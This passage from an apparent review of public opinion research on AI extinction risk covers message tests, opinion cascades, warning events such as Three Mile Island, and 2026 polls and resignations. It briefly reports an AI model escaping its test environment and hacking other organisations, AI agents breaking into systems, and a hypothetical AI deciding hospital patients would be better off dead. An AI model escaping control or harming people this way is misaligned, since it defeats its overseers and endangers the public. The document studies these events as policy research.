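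These gaps are small compared with the variation in individual answers. For moral concern, the gap of seven generations is only about a third of the standard deviation of 21. Probably few people have ever considered whether they care about the 28th generation but not the 29th. Questions about specific policies are easier to understand. *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found in eight studies with 6,464 participants that Americans greatly underestimated support for institutions that would represent future generations. Similarly, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believe in human-caused climate change.

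People can also overestimate how many others share an opinion. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) reports that people underestimate support for affirmative action in countries where most people approve of it and overestimate it where most don't. Concern about extinction from AI was just short of a majority in April 2026, so this pattern doesn't clearly predict whether people would underestimate or overestimate it. The coverage that September may also have led people to overestimate how worried others were.

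Gavrilets and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying or keeping quiet. People change their own minds first and notice only later that others have changed theirs. As a simplified example, suppose that support for a pause jumps from 30% to 60%, and that people's estimate of it then closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month. After one month they think support is 36%, and after four months 48%. Throughout this time, most people support a pause but believe that most others don't. In the fifth month the estimate passes 50%, and anyone who was waiting for a majority can speak out. To an observer, this would look like a sudden shift in opinion, even though people had changed their minds months earlier.

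In the model, episodes of this kind are short and sharp in countries with looser social norms and longer in countries with strict ones. The model wasn't designed for AI, and nobody knows how quickly Americans update their estimates of one another's views on it. Frequent, well-publicised polls would presumably shorten the delay.

### Shifts that reverse, stall or go the other way

Many issues never reach a tipping point. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published ten months before Coxon resigned, suggests reasons why AI extinction risk might be one of them. People avoid reminders of their own death, and they tend to misjudge exponential growth, so they may not see how quickly AI could improve. If so, many people have thresholds too high for any realistic number of worried friends to change their minds.

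Fast changes in opinion about AI have also been fairly small so far. Even the rises in general concern about AI in 2023 and in opposition to local data centres in 2026 were each less than 15 percentage points, far smaller than a jump from 4% to nearly everyone. Concern can also fade, as it did on YouGov's extinction question between 2023 and the end of 2024, although nothing had happened to show that the fear was mistaken.

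A cascade can just as easily lead people to dismiss the risk. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, if the first two people reject a true warning, everyone after them rejects it too. Something like this could start with a headline about Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, which reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns of the AI researchers surveyed. A researcher who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may still mention a more immediate problem when asked what worries her. But readers who see only the headline will conclude that the experts aren't worried, and their friends may then come to believe the same. Herd also worries about a shift in this direction. He points out that public belief in climate change fell for a time while the evidence for it was growing, which he blames on the issue becoming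 politicized.

Opinion can change a great deal without moving the national average. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. If people mostly copy those who share their politics, a warning about extinction could set off a cascade of alarm in one political group and a cascade of dismissal in another, and a poll that reported only the total would not show either one.

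## Which messages about AI risk change minds or move people to act?

A cascade of alarm or dismissal starts with a particular message, which campaigners can choose. Researchers have tested headlines, articles, videos, a public talk and short slogans about AI risk. Some found that warnings of extinction change minds, while others found that extinction is the worst subject to raise with the public. Much of this disagreement arises because they variously measured belief that AI could cause extinction, worry about it, and willingness to act.

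### Raising belief in the risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests, three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about harms that AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

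The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, only about half as large relative to the scale's length. This smaller effect was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Five headlines therefore seem to have a real but small effect on belief.

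A single argument may have even less effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated one argument the third most compelling of the eleven even though it was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

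In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people, 7 raised their estimates, 21 lowered them, and 12 didn't change them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that one-sided tests exaggerate a message's effect in public, where opponents will reply to it.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. It included an expert estimate of around 5% for the chance of extinction. Participants' initial estimates were higher, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so a commenter on the post suggests that the experts' number lowered their estimates. If so, experts' warnings might work better without a number.

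Full-length articles and videos produced larger changes. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* surveyed 350 Americans in April 2023, before and after each read or watched one of seven items, with 50 people per item. Both times, they listed three possible causes of extinction. Of those who saw an item from The Economist, 52% added AI to their list or moved it up, as did 48% of those who read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time and around 30% of those who saw either of two items from Fox News. Average estimates of the probability of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

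The lack of a control group is a serious weakness because participants who have just read that AI could cause extinction may list it as a cause because it is fresh in their minds or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory also suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, each awareness figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and the items differed in length, author and argument as well as in outlet. A better test would show people the same article under two different outlets' names.

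People at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 had much more time with the argument. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares matched before-and-after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

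Estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation, whereas they did not rise in AI Impacts' first round. One possible reason is that Soares was there to answer the counterarguments. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, perhaps because they already knew the arguments, but ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade. Among attendees who had heard a great deal about the subject but did not call themselves experts, 22% raised their estimates. If experts were equally likely to do so, there would still be an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

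This audience had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, ten times the median of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If the talk impressed them less than it impressed those who stayed for the second, the reported average rise is too high. The event also had no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk.

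Messages about AI risk look most effective when researchers ask people whether a message has changed them. Wilson, who advocates a mass movement for AI safety, gave participants in a 2025 pilot about three minutes of educational material. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who want to be helpful can easily say that they have learned something, whereas respondents to AI Impacts' poll had to give a higher number than before to show a change.

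### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test this claim and found no consistent evidence for it. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

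One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated significance of the immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11. Judging by its reported p-value, the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so the drop in the second experiment was probably at least partly chance.

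The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study and argues that different worries about AI usually add to one another. That fits Travis M.'s survey, in which people who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the others. But the critics are concerned about institutions as well as readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a parliamentary committee that spent its only AI hearing of the year on extinction would have no time left for deepfakes, even if every member still worried about them.

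### Moving people to act

Belief and concern matter to a politician only if they lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

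Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. According to the paper, this is because people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, though nobody has tested this explanation directly on messages about AI.

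MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly, but it can't show whether any message would get them to act. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign one. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say. One odd message about an AI therapist making someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other messages as best and worst about equally often.

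Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has tried to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned experiments with eight conditions in the United States and Britain. In 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last, as it had in the American test, but job losses did much worse than they had there, so campaigners can't assume that people will act on the harm they mention most often.

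Messages about job loss may rank highly because people already worry about jobs, even if the messages don't change anyone's mind. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which participants read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on their group. A control group got no date. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date.

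In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages that combined everyday harms from AI with catastrophic ones. It ran two rounds of dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script moved from present problems to catastrophic risks and cited warnings by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

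Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also changed several things between the rounds. In the second script, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The incident may well have made the difference, but this test can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

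### How all these results can be true

A message can make someone more convinced of and more concerned about extinction risk from AI without being the one most likely to make them act. Suppose that Ellen, the voter who dislikes AI because of her nephew's job hunt, reads five headlines about extinction. Her estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 8%, and her concern from 4 to 5 out of 10. When a researcher then asks which message would make her most likely to sign a petition, she still picks the one about jobs.

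The effect of a message also depends on its audience. Most people at the Harvard talk were interested enough in extinction to attend, and participants in online studies are usually paid to read what researchers give them. Someone scrolling on her phone has neither reason to keep reading, so a long article that persuades half of its paid readers might persuade very few people in practice. A slogan about children might get the attention of many more people without changing their beliefs about extinction.

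### What a message has to answer

People's reasons for rejecting the risk suggest what a better message would have to address. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain several objections.

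| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | What a reply would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Why AI deserves attention even if nuclear war or climate change is worse |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | How it could |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Why preparation has to start before AI is dangerous |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% | Why its makers might be unable to program it safely or switch it off |
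| AI has benefits | 9% | How society could reduce the risk and keep the benefits |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | Why an AI wouldn't need feelings to be dangerous |

Fairly few people denied the risk outright. The 23% who wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Many more objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some of them may still want governments to reduce the risk. Among respondents younger than the median, 43% mentioned other priorities, often climate change, compared with 28% of older respondents. A campaigner speaking to students might therefore do better to leave out the comparison, though Rethink Priorities didn't test a version without it.

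Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think this settled the matter. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. The comments date from 2023, and AI has become far more capable since, so this objection may be less common now. Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners stress urgency, but the UC Merced result suggests that hearing an earlier date may not be enough to make people more alarmed. Campaigners may need to explain why waiting would be dangerous.

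Rethink Priorities also cautions that people often make up reasons for a view they hold on other grounds. Someone who objects that AI has no physical body might just find another objection after hearing that it could act through computers and people.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask people which of these objections they hold. The evidence is mixed on how much this helps. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that AI was most persuasive in long conversations packed with information. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports on trials in which personalized messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. Both findings could hold if people are persuaded by the information, and conversation is just one way to deliver it. Neither finding shows how well a chatbot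 would answer doubts about extinction from AI. UK AISI also found that the techniques that made AI more persuasive made it less accurate, and a campaign that won people over with false claims could lose them again when they found out.

### Lead with everyday harms, or with extinction?

Campaigners who want to prevent extinction disagree about whether their message should start with it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says concern about extinction will never outweigh the industry's money unless campaigners join forces with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that tells the public about extinction risk, thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

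*From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains how public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to the way worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda.

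The opposing worry is that the coalition will win its demands but stop addressing extinction risk. A voter who has only heard that chatbots are bad for children will be satisfied with an age limit and have no reason to object when a company trains a far more powerful model for adults. Anton Leicht, a commentator who doubts that a popular movement is a good idea, told Transformer that such a movement could lose sight of extinction risk, and that demands that rally a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar concern about other issues replacing extinction risk, but they respond by telling the public plainly that everyone could die.

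On getting large numbers of people to act, the evidence favours the coalition. Extinction came last in both the American and the British test. Transformer reported that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. But averages can hide a small group of people who respond strongly to a plain warning of extinction. Sherman himself knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's article in Time. That article also produced the largest average rise in estimated risk of the seven items the Observatory tested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, but considers that community's members unusual. A movement may need a few thousand such people to organise it, as well as millions who will sign a petition.

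Strong warnings could also move someone to violence, which message tests don't measure. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI. One case can't show that warnings caused the attack, and the publication Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to much violence against oil executives. It argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

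The claim that everyday harms lead to the wrong policies is only partly right. In Engagious' first round, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports. Campaigners who want only such measures may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. They may need to for measures that would require voters to give up something they value, such as a long halt to AI development.

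Concern also doesn't seem to spread from everyday harms to larger ones by itself. Annenberg's respondents turned against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at age restrictions or parental controls, and that someone has to deliberately link them to broader safeguards. The messages that have raised belief in extinction risk in experiments so far have mostly been about extinction. The data from all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are public, so researchers could check whether the headlines about present harms also raised that belief.

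Engagious' second script combines both kinds of message, starting with jobs and children and ending with threats to humanity. This is promising, particularly since talk of extinction doesn't seem to reduce concern about present harms. But Engagious never tested the reverse order, or the extinction argument alone with the same incident in it, so we don't know whether opening with everyday harms helped. A better experiment would randomly assign people to each version and then offer them two real petitions, one for age limits on chatbots and one for limits on how powerful AI may become. If people who saw the everyday message signed only the first petition, Leicht's worry would be justified. If they signed both, campaigners could use Sherman's indirect approach with more confidence.

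## Do incidents and public warnings change opinion, and does the change last?

Campaigners can't control what news people have just heard. Most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard about the AI model's escape from its test environment when it happened, but one researcher's resignation in September 2026 was prominent in the news.

Both were warning events, meaning incidents or public warnings that make a danger look more real to many people at once. People who work on AI safety usually call them "warning shots". AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes a stricter definition of the term that covers only global catastrophes, and nothing that happened in 2026 would meet it.

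### How an event gets attention, and why attention fades

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched the amount of news coverage each issue received. Editors might have been covering what voters already cared about, so Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder later ran an experiment. They showed volunteers the evening news for several days and secretly added stories about a particular problem to the broadcasts some of them saw. People who saw extra stories about weak American defences came to rank defence as more important.

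Researchers call this effect agenda-setting. It makes people consider an issue more important but doesn't necessarily change their position on it. For example, a viewer can decide that defence matters more without wanting the government to spend more on it.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which put an issue on the agenda. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such events matter because companies and officials who like the existing policy can usually keep a problem out of public debate, but they can't do so once everyone has seen the damage from, for example, an oil spill.

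Birkland found that the response also depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Few organisations campaign about hurricanes between storms, but environmental groups had long wanted stricter rules for oil tankers when the Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

Public attention to a problem rarely lasts. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", with the environment as his main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, who feel confident that the country can solve it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news. Afterwards people pay less attention than at the peak but more than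 at the start, and any agencies or programmes created during the cycle continue to operate.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from the problem, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. AI extinction risk clearly meets the first condition and seems to meet the second. It may not meet the third, because AI companies keep producing news.

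Nobody has tested Downs's theory on AI. It would predict the fall in YouGov's concern figure from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024. Concern then recovered. The theory allows for both a fall and a recovery, which makes it hard to refute.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released some radioactive gas, but AI Impacts describes the harm as too small to measure.

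The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected three decades of polls on nuclear power. Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Just afterwards, each side had about 45%. Support recovered within a few months and then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident led to a second wave of coverage. By the mid-1980s, a clear majority opposed new plants. But in 2010, 62% told Gallup that they favoured nuclear energy as a source of electricity, though Gallup's question wasn't about building new plants.

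The accident therefore changed people's views on the issue as well as how much attention they paid to it. It also reduced the share of people without an opinion from over 20% to under 10%, although these figures must come from a different poll, since 60% in favour and 30% against leave only 10% undecided.

Earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people and received much less attention, so the amount of harm can't explain this reaction. Many Americans already distrusted the industry, and less than two weeks before the accident, cinemas had started showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a power company that covers up a near-meltdown. Evening television news gave 40% of its coverage to the accident in the first week. A spokesman for the plant insisted that there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", but regulators soon contradicted him. Each of these factors probably made the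 reaction stronger, but we can't tell from one accident by how much.

According to AI Impacts, the Three Mile Island accident reinforced an existing trend away from building nuclear plants in the United States, although people often blame it for the end of construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had existed since 1975, safety rules were getting stricter, and companies had already cancelled many planned plants. After the accident, President Carter appointed a commission whose findings led to a reorganisation of the regulator. But the regulator still often failed to inspect plants, and its inspectors often didn't know what needed to change. The industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better. No new plant began construction for decades, but the earlier rules and the economics of nuclear power might have prevented most new construction anyway.

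Public fear also had different effects in different countries. Opponents of nuclear power allied with larger movements in the United States and Finland, and with the new Green Party in Germany. In France, where nuclear power was about as popular as in those countries, opponents had no such allies and failed to stop construction.

AI Impacts lists other events that had surprising effects. Mad cow disease had almost nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but opposition to them rose by more than 10 percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and the EU in effect stopped approving them. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, yet policy on risky virus research has not changed significantly. The list mostly contains events that activists managed to use, so it probably exaggerates how often an accident leads to new policy.

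### The events of 2026

AI was becoming more important to Americans before the year's main warnings. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, but no other issue had risen as much over the previous year. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned in a post that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that the post drew roughly a million views in two days.

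In April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Axios pointed out later that month that no regulator had forced Anthropic to be careful and that other companies might not be. No published poll isolates the effect of this announcement on the public, but AI was still a top issue for very few voters when The Argument polled them at the start of June.

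The reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems came in July, followed by the letter from employees of AI companies. Its signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Existential Risk Observatory ran no survey between December and August, so the rise in awareness it found could have happened before or after any of these events.

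On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). OpenAI published several blog posts expressing concern the following weekend. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and Fortune (2026) reports that he began a media tour the same day. Within a day, Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the risk. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

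Coxon's post had 159 million views by the 10th, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). On the 11th, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it. On the 16th, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. Sanders and Casar formally unveiled their bill a week later.

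Sharma and Coxon had both left the same company and given similar warnings, but Coxon's post drew over a hundred times as many views. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings didn't spread widely because the public wasn't yet receptive, and that the July incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had changed this by September. Lichtenberg stresses anger at data centres instead, but also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A few large accounts sharing a post at the right moment can start one.

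One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Coxon's post may also have spread further because it came days after OpenAI's warnings and because a senior colleague quickly backed it. If chance played a large part, a similar resignation next year could easily attract no more attention than Sharma's did.

### Attention surged, but the verdict on AI barely changed

The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives.

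| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A shift as large as the one after Three Mile Island would have been obvious.

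Most of the change had come earlier. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, when AI was getting far less attention than it did in September. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% to 27%. People thus turned against AI gradually while few of them were paying much attention, and their overall opinion hardly changed when attention surged.

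This makes sense for a voter like Ellen, whose nephew can't find work and who would already have answered "more harm" in March. Coxon's post might give her a much more serious reason for that answer, but her poll answer would be the same. People who find chatbots useful could also start to fear extinction without changing their answer about daily life. Two days after Coxon's post, Axios wrote that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of its builders fear it could destroy humanity.

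Quinnipiac's question therefore measures only whether people feel positively or negatively about AI, and opinions about the risk itself may have moved more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September. The best evidence on extinction is the rise in concern among liberals, but YouGov measured that rise from 2023, so some or all of it may have happened before Coxon resigned.

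It is also unclear how much salience rose. View counts leave little doubt that attention rose, although nobody seems to have published figures on web searches or news coverage for comparison. It is less clear whether the issue gained political weight. Gallup's technology category was still at only 1% in September, but Gallup usually interviews people in the first half of the month, so some of them may have answered before they had heard of Coxon.

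SmarterArticles argues that belief in the risk rose in September while behaviour didn't change. Its main evidence is that only about 300 people joined a London protest that was then the largest about AI safety, and that Gallup left AI off a list of 16 national worries. But the protest was in February and the Gallup survey in March, so neither can show how people responded to a warning in September. They do show how little people were doing about AI beforehand. Measuring a change would require counting protesters, petition signatures or calls to Congress before and after the warning.

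In Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, about half of respondents thought that the AI leaders giving warnings believed what they were saying. For the rest, a warning from an executive may have drawn their attention to AI without making it seem more dangerous.

### Has the rise in concern lasted?

No poll published by early December appears to have repeated any of September's questions about extinction. Roser's mid-November review of recent surveys still used Quinnipiac's September figure on threats to human survival. The newest survey in the review, which Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Of 2,545 adults, 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Americans were still negative about AI a month after Coxon resigned, as they had been before.

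Quinnipiac could find out whether concern has lasted by repeating its survival question, on which 73% were concerned in September. With a sample like the one in March, a result below about 69% would be good evidence that concern had fallen. A result near 73% would show that concern had lasted a few months, longer than the recovery in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

That history suggests it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from the first poll that shows concern falling. Support for nuclear power had recovered by the summer of 1979, but then the official report put the accident back in the news. AI companies, legislators and former employees are likely to prompt renewed coverage many times. Nobody knows whether each round will add to people's concern or just make them tired of the subject.

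### Does political action require a disaster?

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that political will to act on AI can arise without a disaster. Many people who worry about AI assume that governments won't act until it has caused something like Chernobyl, and some even hope for such a disaster. Krueger has watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Lost jobs could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped human control. Krueger also thinks the main obstacle is that people aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation, and that public statements and minor incidents can change this. In September, senators from both parties responded within about two days to a warning that involved no deaths, which supports him on this point.

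Krueger also argues that industrial accidents are the wrong comparison for AI extinction risk. Politicians could wait for a reactor to melt down before acting, because a meltdown was unlikely to kill them. Extinction would kill them too, so he argues that they would treat the risk as seriously as a possible war once they understood it. His example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

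But the governments that first recognised this power responded by trying to build the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted nuclear disarmament, but by then they had seen Hiroshima, and they never agreed on the details. The example supports Krueger's claim that leaders can take a danger seriously before it has harmed anyone, but it also suggests that they may respond by racing to get the dangerous technology first.

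Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that a disaster would help much. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and decides that some patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she knew enough about linguistics to be shocked that a computer could hold a conversation. Within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. She therefore wants campaigners to spend their time explaining the risk now.

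Three Mile Island partly supports her view, since *The China Syndrome* had just shown large audiences what a meltdown was. But in a New York Times poll, 36% of respondents believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, so people who badly misunderstood nuclear power were frightened anyway. Prior understanding may affect what people ask governments to do more than it affects whether they are afraid.

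In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to AI development analysed what a successful warning event would require. The event would have to happen, and happen early enough for governments to act. It would have to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People would have to blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, and someone would have to have a workable policy ready. They applied most of these conditions to events that people often expect to serve as warnings.

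| Event | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to create a pandemic | Investigators may never prove that AI was involved, and governments would want its help in fighting the disease. |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off fuel or power | People already expect such attacks, and they might demand better AI defences. |
| Armed robots police a crowd | Each step towards this has been gradual, and people might blame the police or the manufacturer. |

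Coxon's resignation meets several of the conditions. It was sudden, it was plainly about AI, and Sanders and Casar had announced a bill five days earlier. But it was less vivid, because nothing visibly went wrong. Something did go wrong in the July incidents, but most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard about them.

The analysis concludes that a warning event that leads to an adequate response may well never happen, so governments shouldn't wait for one. Whether this is too pessimistic depends partly on how many events there are. Suppose each event that happens has an 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions, independently of the rest. It would have about a 21% chance of meeting all seven (0.8⁷), but with ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all seven would be about 90%. The real odds are probably worse, because similar events tend to fail for the same reasons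 and each one makes the next less surprising.

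## What do people support when they say they support an AI pause?

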